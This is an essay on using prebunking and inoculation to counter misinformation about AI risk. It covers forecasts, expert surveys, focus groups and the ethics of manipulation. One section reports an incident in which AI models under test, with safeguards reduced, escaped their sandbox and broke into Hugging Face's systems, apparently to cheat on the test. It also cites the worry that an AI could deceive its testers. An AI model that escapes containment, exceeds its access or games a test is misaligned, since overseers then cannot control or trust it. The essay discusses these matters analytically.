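To test inoculation on AI risk, researchers would need a misleading article that dismisses the danger, and they would have to decide what makes it misleading. Researchers in the climate experiments could compare claims with a known figure, but no such figure exists for a catastrophe that has not happened. Still, many claims about AI risk are about the past or present, such as what an AI system did during a test or what a company is building, and communicators can check those.

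### Baum's two kinds of falsehood

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed inoculation in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). He places claims that are already clearly false and claims that may later turn out to be false at opposite ends of a continuum.

Baum's example of a clearly false claim was the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's 2018 statement that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Baum replied with a survey that had counted 45 such projects. They included one at Harvard, as well as DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for £400 million, and OpenAI, which then had $1 billion in pledged funding.

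That list refutes the claim that no projects existed. Pinker also called AGI "commercially dubious" and "barely coherent", and Baum goes a little far in treating those remarks as clearly false too. The first was a business forecast that nobody could yet check. Baum answers the second by pointing out that AGI has its own journal and professional society, but those don't show that the idea is coherent.

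Baum suggests warning people that they may hear claims that nobody is trying to build AGI, then describing the projects that are trying to build it. The message might also explain why some people make these claims, though their motives are harder to document than the projects. Baum based the proposal on inoculation research about other subjects, including Cook's climate experiments, and did not test it.

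Claims that may later prove false are harder to prebunk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a superintelligent AI could trick its human testers into thinking it was safe. Ben Goertzel, who develops AGI, thinks testers would find the problem earlier, before the system was clever enough to deceive them. Only one of them can be right about any particular AI system, so Baum counts the other view as misinformation, although nobody knows which one that is. This definition makes sense, but it doesn't help someone writing a prebunk, who has to know which claim to refute. Baum accepts that unresolved claims need basic research first.

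### Matters of record, forecasts and judgements of value

Baum's unresolved claims are forecasts, which evidence may eventually settle. Judgements of value, such as how much risk is acceptable, need a separate category because evidence cannot settle them. The table sorts invented examples of claims from both sides of the debate.

| Kind of claim | Dismissing the danger | Exaggerating the danger | What a prebunk can honestly refute |
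|---|---|---|---|
| Matter of record | No company is trying to build AI that outthinks people. | An AI has already tried to wipe out humanity. | The claim itself |
| Forecast | AI will stay harmless for at least 50 years. | AI will kill everyone by 2030. | The certainty, but not the prediction |
| Judgement of value | The benefits of AI are worth any risk. | No benefit could justify building AI. | Only the facts that people cite in support |

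A communicator who refutes only claims that the record contradicts will probably refute more dismissals than warnings, even though the test is the same for both. The newsletter Understanding AI describes two extremes in the current debate. Some people, such as Nate Soares, believe that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, and some sceptics believe that AI is practically useless. Anyone can check the sceptics' claim because it is about existing products, but Soares's claim is about a system that nobody has built. A campaign should say that refuting more dismissals does not make the warnings true.

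Forecasts stated with certainty are the easiest to discredit, but only after their date has passed. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, "AI will kill everyone by 2030" will be false. Forecasts that give a probability are much harder to refute. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If nothing happens, the second person has done slightly better, because they gave that outcome a 99% chance instead of 90%. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, which is almost no evidence for one estimate over the other, so a communicator could not honestly call either one false in a prebunk. A ratio of 20, which statisticians often call strong evidence, would take 32 independent cases, since 1.1³² ≈ 21.

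However, people can check who made a forecast and when. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this forecast and gives reasons to doubt it. Anthropic's statement is enough to refute the claim that no serious company expects such systems soon, but using it to tell people that powerful AI will certainly arrive by early 2027 would be a misuse.

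### A sound message about an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the models were trying to get the test's solution.

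A communicator could use this incident to answer the claim that AI escapes human control only in films.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Forewarning | "You may hear that AI only gets out of control in films. People who tell you this can sound very sensible." |
| Weakened claim | "They may say that AI is just software and stays where its makers put it." |
| Refutation | "In July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI models had got out of a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face." |
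| Limits | "OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. By its account, they were looking for the test's answers. This incident can't tell us whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe." |
| Way to check | "Hugging Face confirmed the break-in, and you can look up the news reports from that week." |

The message works because the claim it answers is absolute. One real incident disproves "only in films", so the communicator doesn't need to know how often such incidents occur or what they will lead to. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are a good sign that documented incidents can refute a claim.

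The evidence for the break-in is strong. Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible before OpenAI identified the models as its own. The evidence for the models' aim is less certain because it comes from OpenAI's preliminary findings, so the message attributes that claim to the company.

The fourth part will probably make the message less frightening. It also leaves opponents with little to expose, because the audience already knows the safeguards were down.

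The same facts can be used to prebunk an exaggeration. People may hear that an AI has already tried to attack humanity, and a prebunk can explain that the models did break into a company's systems, but apparently to cheat on a test. A campaign that published both messages would be harder to accuse of taking sides.

### Company leaders' warnings and a real incident

This incident also featured in a small study of how people react to different kinds of evidence about AI risk. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened.

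The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering. It recommends the new script for men and women of both ideologies.

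One plausible reason is that most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies, but it takes less trust to believe an incident happened when two companies have confirmed it. If so, documented facts would be both the most honest material for a prebunk and the most likely to work with members of both parties.

The evidence for this is thin. The Engagious memo does not give the number of participants, their dial ratings or the name of a sponsor, and there was no control group. Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced the argument that AI is making people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could differences between the participants. The much larger survey by Trippenbach and colleagues does not resolve this, because it came before the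 incident.

The participants may also have concluded too much from the incident, which shows that AI models can get out of a test environment when their safeguards are down. It is some evidence about more serious losses of control but does not show that they are likely. Engagious blurs this distinction when it describes science fiction becoming "science reality". Nobody has tested whether the story would persuade people as well if it included the limits of what the incident shows. Engagious also says the incident involved deception, but the Axios report mentions none. Communicators should leave that detail out unless they have a source for it.

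The script's reference to science fiction is risky. Baum thought people might dismiss superintelligence because they see a machine uprising as a film plot, and that pictures of the Terminator don't help. In the August groups, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and series. Engagious thinks the script gave them a familiar reference point, but the memo cannot show whether the films made the danger seem more real.

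Engagious also tested a script of optimistic claims about AI. Participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem, so those claims probably don't need a prebunk.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The memo's interventions include government tests of AI systems and a requirement that companies report worrying incidents. So a campaign for such rules may not need to convince people of any forecast.

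### How forecasts about AI have aged

Forecasts make poor refutations because so many have been wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

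| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
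| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on economic output and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

The revenue figure also answers Pinker's doubt about whether trying to build AGI made commercial sense.

Todd's comparison covers a short period, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey of 421 people and found a smaller error. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about one programming test, predicting 88% when the best score was about 81%, but too cautious about revenue, which was almost double their forecast. Most respondents followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, so their accuracy doesn't contradict Todd's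 finding that most other people expected slower progress than occurred.

The same group expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Three-quarters of the group thought that AI able to do every job had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. People who are worried about AI may therefore overestimate how much the public shares their priorities.

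Some predictions of AI progress have been too fast. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast of AGI by the end of 2025, with AGI defined as an algorithm as good as the forecaster at proving theorems. It also marks as false Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI soon reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same team, estimates that events were moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that speed, an event the scenario places 20 months after its start would happen two to nine months late.

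A forecaster's record on one question is also a poor guide to the next. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025. But when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

These records are mainly about what AI can do, so they don't show that forecasts of catastrophe are also too cautious. Abilities can improve quickly without causing a disaster, as the economic figures suggest for jobs. The records support the earlier advice to base refutations on dated events instead of AI's current limits. For example, the claim that AI cannot solve a major open problem in mathematics became false in September 2026, but it will still be true in ten years that AI has solved one.

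### A message that treats a forecast as settled

Suppose that a communicator had seen the AI researchers' answers about mathematics in early 2025 and used them in this prebunk:

> People who sell AI will soon tell you that it can outthink the best human experts. That is hype. More than a thousand AI researchers have estimated when AI will solve one of the great open problems in mathematics, and the typical answer was about 2054. AI won't be clever enough to be dangerous for decades.

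The message has all the parts of an inoculation, and every sentence except the last could have passed a careful fact-check. The survey result is real, but it shows only what researchers expected, and the message uses it as proof of what would happen. People who remembered the lesson in September 2026 would have had a reason to reject accurate news, and a booster would have made this problem worse.

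The last sentence contains a second forecast, that AI cannot be dangerous until it is brilliant at mathematics. The survey did not cover this forecast. A system with ordinary abilities could still do harm if people relied on it too much or used it as a weapon.

Campaigners who warn about AI can make the same mistake by saying, "Some people will tell you that we have plenty of time. They are wrong, because AI will escape human control in 2027." Readers cannot check this before 2027. If it doesn't happen that year, opponents can use the failed prediction against later warnings, including sound ones.

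Both messages would be honest if they refuted the certainty of the forecasts: "You will hear people promise that dangerous AI is decades away, and others name the year it will take over. Nobody knows. In 2024, AI researchers thought a breakthrough in mathematics was 30 years off, and it took less than two. Other people expected AGI by 2025 and were wrong." This version gives people a reason to ask what a forecast is based on, whichever side it comes from. It is also less likely to go out of date, because it relies on predictions whose results are already known. But it may encourage people to ignore all forecasts, so an experiment should check whether they still respond to well-supported ones.

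### Judgements about acceptable risk

People can agree on the facts and the forecasts and still disagree about what to do. Two people may both think a new AI system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but one may accept that risk for the sake of new medicines, while the other may think no company should be allowed to take it. Neither has made a factual error, so a prebunk has nothing to correct.

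Americans are divided on such questions. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. Presenting either position as misinformation would mean telling a large part of the public that their values are mistaken.

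Many arguments about AI combine a forecast with a judgement. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) reviews several. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was unlikely within 25 years and therefore not worth attention yet. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who also study AI, replied that it deserved attention even if it took longer than that. They challenged his conclusion without disputing his forecast. Their reply is a good model for public debate, but both positions are reasonable, so a forewarning about people who want to mislead would be out of place.

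The tobacco industry also used uncertainty as an argument for inaction, to put off regulation. The full paper, reprinted in Logan and Braga (2020), *AI and the Singularity*, describes how the industry set up a research committee in 1954 and promoted scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer, when the evidence was already substantial but less conclusive than it is today. Baum thinks the tactic could work even better for superintelligence because the uncertainty is so hard to resolve, although most of the scepticism in the review appeared to be honest. A communicator cannot refute the statement that the danger of AI is uncertain, because it is true. But they can fairly point out that governments often regulate uncertain risks, and let people decide whether this one should be regulated too.

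Polls can, however, check factual claims about what other people value. The AP-NORC poll disproves the claim that hardly anyone wants the government to keep AI under human control, and the Wisconsin survey disproves the claim that everyone wants to stop AI.

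## Prebunking when experts disagree

Communicators can also use surveys to check claims about what experts think. "No serious AI researcher worries about extinction" is false, and so is "The experts agree that AI will wipe us out." A communicator could prebunk either claim, but would then have to say what experts do believe. Climate campaigns can do that by citing a single number. Experts on AI risk agree about some things, but not about how likely a catastrophe is.

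### Where experts agree and where they split

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Over 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Some experts think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think that even human extinction is plausible. They disagree because they have different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to act against people's wishes, and where people will use them.

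Bengio and colleagues define loss of control strictly, as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and the break-in at Hugging Face does not appear to meet that definition. They concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to cause such a situation, but they considered evidence only up to December 2025. Anyone who quotes this conclusion in a prebunk should include that date.

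Experts agree more about whether the danger deserves attention. Bengio and colleagues write that, despite the uncertainty, managing it could require substantial advance preparation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026), an international document, includes assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

The difference between attention and probability is clearest in Field's (2025) survey of 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because the two figures add up to 120%, at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both statements. These views are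 consistent, since people can overstate a risk that still deserves concern.

Experts can also share a concern while giving very different probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, both may want governments to test AI systems, just as few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. But in Field's survey, 42% of respondents said that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Only about 10% of the people contacted replied, so the survey's percentages are rough.

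Experts may agree most about who should act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts and 24 risks. The experts answered anonymously, saw each other's answers and reasons, and could then change their own. When they chose their three biggest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. Yet for most of the risks, they reached a consensus that developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible for addressing them. Consensus meant that 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median (the middle answer) on a five-point scale. The experts gave governments and regulators similarly high responsibility ratings.

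A campaign could therefore truthfully say that experts on this panel largely agreed that AI developers should deal with the risks. That view is partly a value judgement, though, which people can reasonably reject.

The newest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. On average, the experts gave a 70% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity by 2040. Among them, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The institute's summary gives no estimate of the chance of extinction, and people who expect AI to do more good than harm may still see some chance of a disaster.

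### Disagreement and uncertainty

Experts' forecasts vary partly because experts disagree with each other and partly because each expert is unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the same panel's first results, attributes roughly half of the variation to each cause. So even if the experts agreed, their forecasts would still be uncertain.

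The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carried a $1 million prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

A message that quoted only the median of 60% would make these experts seem much closer to agreement than they were.

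### Why AI has no equivalent of the 97% figure

The 97% figure for climate change is the share of scientists who accept a finding about something that is already happening. Researchers can calculate that share because each scientist either accepts the finding or doesn't. The question about AI is how likely a future event is, and each expert answers with a probability. Because both figures are percentages, readers could easily mistake "a 5% chance, according to experts" for "5% of experts believe it".

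It is also unclear whose opinions to count. People who build AI systems know how the systems work, while people who study AI safety have thought more about how the systems could go wrong. In Field's survey, the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Learning about those ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them.

Survey results also depend on the question asked. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

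The survey doesn't fully support that answer. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about fraud or lost jobs, which seem more certain. Another 4% of the answers concerned the alignment and control of AI, which many people would group with extinction. But 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, so the results don't suggest that the profession is afraid either.

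O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking for probabilities hide how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. They particularly criticise the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which is still a common source of figures on extinction. Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but the results do not appear to be out yet.

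The table shows how much the answer depends on the question.

| Survey | Experts | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5%, or 10% with one wording |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worries you most about AI | 3% named existential risk |
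| Field | 111 | Published in 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | Late 2025 | Chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities | Average of 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel | April–May 2026 | AI's effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% expected a positive effect |

The 21.5% from Saeri and colleagues uses a much broader definition of catastrophe than the 5%. It covers more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. In forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues also found that the average fell to 12% when the experts imagined governments and companies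 taking practical, cost-effective measures.

A campaign could accurately quote any row of this table, and someone who had heard a different row would have good reason to feel misled.

### Two honest summaries of one survey

Even a single survey leaves a choice. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% for most versions of the question. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more. A communicator could therefore write either of these sentences:

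- "The typical AI researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something as bad."
- "More than a third of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something as bad."

Both statements are true. The first makes the disaster sound unlikely, since it implies a 95% chance that it won't happen. The second suggests that many scientists are alarmed, and a hurried reader may remember "a third" as the probability of the disaster.

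Both can be true at once. Suppose ten researchers give estimates of 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 90%.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Mean | 16% |
| Share who said 5% or less | 60% |
| Share who said 5% or more | 60% |
| Share who said 10% or more | 40% |
| Share who said 30% or more | 20% |

The mean is over three times the median because of a few high answers. The researcher who said 90% accounts for 9 of the mean's 16 percentage points. Answers in the real survey had a similar distribution, with a mean of 16.2% for one version of the question, as Kestin and Soares note. Two people said exactly 5%, so the third and fourth rows are both correct. A campaigner who wants to alarm people can report that 60% of these researchers put the chance at 5% or more, while an opponent can report that 60% put it at 5% or less.

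News reports have differed in the same way. Semafor reported that nearly 58% of the researchers agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences. The sentence doesn't give a probability, but the figure is probably the share who put the chance at 5% or more. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.

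Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace, in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These results are good evidence against a large bias, though 85% of those invited did not take part.

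Grace thinks the estimates are useful because they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, but doesn't claim that they are reliable forecasts. A prebunk can use the survey for the same purpose, whichever summary it quotes. To be fair to readers, it should give both sides of the distribution: "Half of the researchers said 5% or less, but more than a third said 10% or more."

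### When experts are less worried than the audience

According to the gateway belief model, learning what experts think changes people's own beliefs. This effect helped climate campaigns because most people underestimated the scientific consensus. On AI, many people estimate the risk as higher than the typical expert does. In the polls by AI Impacts, people's first estimates of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The audience at the Harvard book event typically chose the 40% to 60% range.

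This may explain why the argument from expert opinion ranked last at raising estimates in the AI Impacts polls. People were told that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, and a reader of the results suggested that the 5% lowered their answers. The polls did not test this explanation, and with about 45 people for each argument, it could also have ranked last by chance.

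The explanation is still plausible. If everyone who reads the 5% figure moves a third of the way towards it, someone who started at 2% rises to 3%, but the average falls from 24% to 24 − (24 − 5) / 3 ≈ 17.7%. In the same polls, participants gave substantially lower estimates when they answered by pressing buttons, two of which were labelled "<1%" and "1–5%", which suggests that small numbers can influence people. Nathan Young, who helped to run the polls, thought the buttons made low answers seem more acceptable.

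A campaign that wants people to be well informed should accept lower estimates, because people with no better information are often right to move towards what experts think. It should still tell them that the 5% comes from 2023, and that experts have underestimated AI progress in several forecasts since then.

### How people react to open disagreement

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) looked at research on other subjects and found that people's reactions depended on the kind of scientific uncertainty. Messages that gave probabilities or margins of error mostly had positive effects or none, while messages that reported disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects.

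Presenting experts' disagreement about AI as a margin of error would be misleading, even though people react to that better. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around their average of 21.5%. The range shows only how precisely they measured their experts' average opinion. It does not mean that the true chance of a catastrophe lies between those numbers.

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found in a survey experiment that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental rules. Experts disagree much more about AI risk. Among the researchers Field mentions, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero.

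In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) tested warnings and corrections as defences against messages that stress the uncertainty in science to make people doubt that scientists agree. One topic was carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon that could help produce energy. The politicised message reduced support for the technology. Warning people in advance to disregard such messages protected their support better than correcting the message afterwards. Corrections worked mainly for people the researchers had encouraged to form an accurate opinion.

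This is some of the closest evidence for prebunking claims about a new technology. It favours warnings over corrections, whereas McGuire's 1961 experiment found almost no difference between them. But the warning defended a real scientific consensus. Experts do disagree about AI, so a campaign that told people to ignore anyone who says so would mislead them.

### Prebunking the wrong conclusion

A campaign could instead admit the disagreement and prebunk the mistaken conclusion that there is therefore nothing to worry about. Some people do reason in a similar way. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked members of the public about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems were more important, 23% did not believe that AI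 would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not yet a threat. Many in the last group seemed to think it obvious that a future danger needs no attention now.

A prebunk might read:

> Some people will tell you not to worry about AI because experts disagree. Others will tell you that experts agree a disaster is coming. Experts do disagree. In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something as bad at 5% or less, and more than a third put it at 10% or more. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was safe, you would want it inspected before you drove across, but you wouldn't take their disagreement as proof that it was about to collapse.

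The message refutes one claim with a fact and the other by explaining its faulty logic. The explanation will stay valid even if a new survey changes the numbers. Christner and colleagues also found that when people read a correction before the misinformation, only explaining the logic worked, though their experiment was about carbon dioxide.

The bridge comparison has limits. Inspecting a bridge costs little, while delaying an AI system could also delay a new medicine. Engineers have seen many bridges fall and know why, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. So the message is a fair argument for testing AI systems and studying the danger, but it can't justify a ban.

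Nobody appears to have tested such a message on AI, and related results are not very encouraging. In the 12-country climate study, the text that admitted costs and uncertainty did not protect people's beliefs, though the other texts did no better. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments without answering them, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The explanation at the end of the prebunk is meant to prevent this, but people may remember that experts disagree and forget why the disagreement doesn't settle the matter.

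Aklin and Urpelainen's work raises the objection that the prebunk itself could reduce support for action by telling people about a disagreement they might never have heard of. This matters less if many of them would hear of it anyway. The invented figures below show the share of people who support safety tests for AI after reading one of two messages.

| Message | Support if nobody contradicts it | Support after hearing that experts disagree |
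|---|---|---|
| "Most experts say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks." | 76% | 66% |
| The prebunk above | 70% | 69% |

If q is the share of people who later hear that experts disagree, support is 76 − 10q per cent after the first message and 70 − q per cent after the prebunk. These are equal when q = 2/3, so the prebunk leaves more support only if over two-thirds of the audience hear about the disagreement. People who follow AI news almost certainly will, but others may not.

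Researchers could replace these invented figures with real ones by randomly assigning each person one of the messages and then showing half of each group an article about the disagreement. They should ask people to estimate the risk at the start and report results separately for those above and below the experts' median, because a rise in one group could otherwise cancel out a fall in the other. They should also check afterwards whether people can say what experts think, because a message that raises support for safety tests may still leave people with a false picture of expert opinion.

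## Where prebunking becomes manipulation

A communicator who wins support by knowingly leaving people with a false impression of expert opinion has manipulated them. Most cases are less clear. An honest prebunk and a dishonest one can have the same components and work equally well, so testing their effectiveness won't show which one is honest.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Manipulation usually means influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most theories of manipulation into three kinds, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

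The best-known version of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason defines it as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, call it "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". A later paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators look for and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. This definition misses some ordinary cases, such as nagging and guilt trips, in which people know what is being done to them.

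Theories that define manipulation as trickery fit prebunking better than theories that define it as pressure, which cover tactics such as emotional blackmail that a short video can hardly use. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", and knows that they are bad. Robert Noggle extended the idea to attention and emotion, so that making people dwell on something irrelevant or feel a fear that doesn't suit the situation is also manipulative.

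On Noggle's account, graphic pictures of what smoking does to people are not obviously manipulative, even if viewers learn nothing new, because smoking really is that dangerous. Experts disagree about how much fear of AI is appropriate, so nobody can show that frightening messages about AI are manipulative in general. Individual messages are easier to judge. Frightening people with an invented incident is manipulative on any of these theories that involve deception.

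Sincere campaigners are more likely to fall into what Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls rational manipulation. The persuader believes the conclusion and argues for it with true statements, but deliberately leaves out a fact because the audience might take it as evidence for the other side, and the audience has no strong reason to expect the omission. For example, a campaigner for strict AI laws might leave out that most researchers in a large survey thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. An opponent might leave out that more than a third of researchers in another survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more.

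Breakey considers this wrong because the audience has not agreed to it. It also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", since the tactic works only if people don't know about it. Breakey allows two relevant excuses. One is that nobody has time to mention everything, though this excuse is weaker in a long campaign. The other is that people expect lawyers, salespeople and politicians to argue for one side. A group that presents its prebunks as protection against one-sided persuasion cannot easily use the second excuse.

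### Teaching a skill

Supporters of technique-based inoculation often answer the charge of manipulation by saying that they teach a skill. PERIL's *Prebunking Against Online Hate*, from an extremism research lab at American University, says, "It does not tell people what to think." This is a good answer when a campaign teaches people something they can also use to judge the campaign, such as how to spot a false dichotomy in its adverts, rather than only which people to distrust.

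But PERIL also describes a prebunk as a weakened version of "a harmful narrative", and somebody has to decide which narratives are harmful. That is easy for antisemitic conspiracy theories, PERIL's main example, but much of the debate about AI is over which narratives are harmful. A video on emotional manipulation that takes every example from warnings about AI would teach viewers to recognize manipulation, but also that warnings about AI are manipulative.

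Communicators have to choose some examples, but that doesn't excuse choosing slanted ones. The encyclopedia discusses a similar defence of "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. It answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door.

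*Foolproof*, Boston Review's critical review of van der Linden's book, traces inoculation theory to the fear that American soldiers had been "brainwashed" and that anyone could be. It argues that worries about misinformation still draw on the idea that most people are easily fooled. Breakey uses the term epistemic paternalism for controlling what people learn in order to improve their beliefs, and thinks some forms can be justified if the audience knows about them.

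### Evidential preemption

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) is the closest philosophical study of the forewarning. In evidential preemption, a speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that they will later meet evidence against it, which they should regard as misleading or already taken into account. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) quotes one of Begby's examples, in which the television presenter Bill O'Reilly told viewers in 2015 that President Obama would blame falling wages on an inherited recession, but that the real causes were machines and the cost of doing business. This was a forewarning without an advance refutation, because O'Reilly gave viewers no reason to reject Obama's explanation.

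Begby argues that warning people that the other side's evidence is misleading can change what it is rational for them to believe. If we trust someone's claim, we normally also trust that they have weighed the evidence for it, so we have reason to accept their warning too.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose someone is 80% sure, on a trusted speaker's word, that a new AI system is under control. A researcher then says it isn't. If researchers are four times as likely to say this when a system is out of control as when it is under control, the listener should divide the 4 to 1 odds that the system is under control by four. That gives 1 to 1, or 50%.

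Now suppose the speaker had added, "That researcher will say it's out of control whatever the facts are." If the listener believes this, the researcher's statement is equally likely whether it is true or false, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the listener is still 80% sure. The researcher may have excellent evidence, but it no longer affects the listener's belief. Begby calls the exploitative use of this effect "epistemic grooming".

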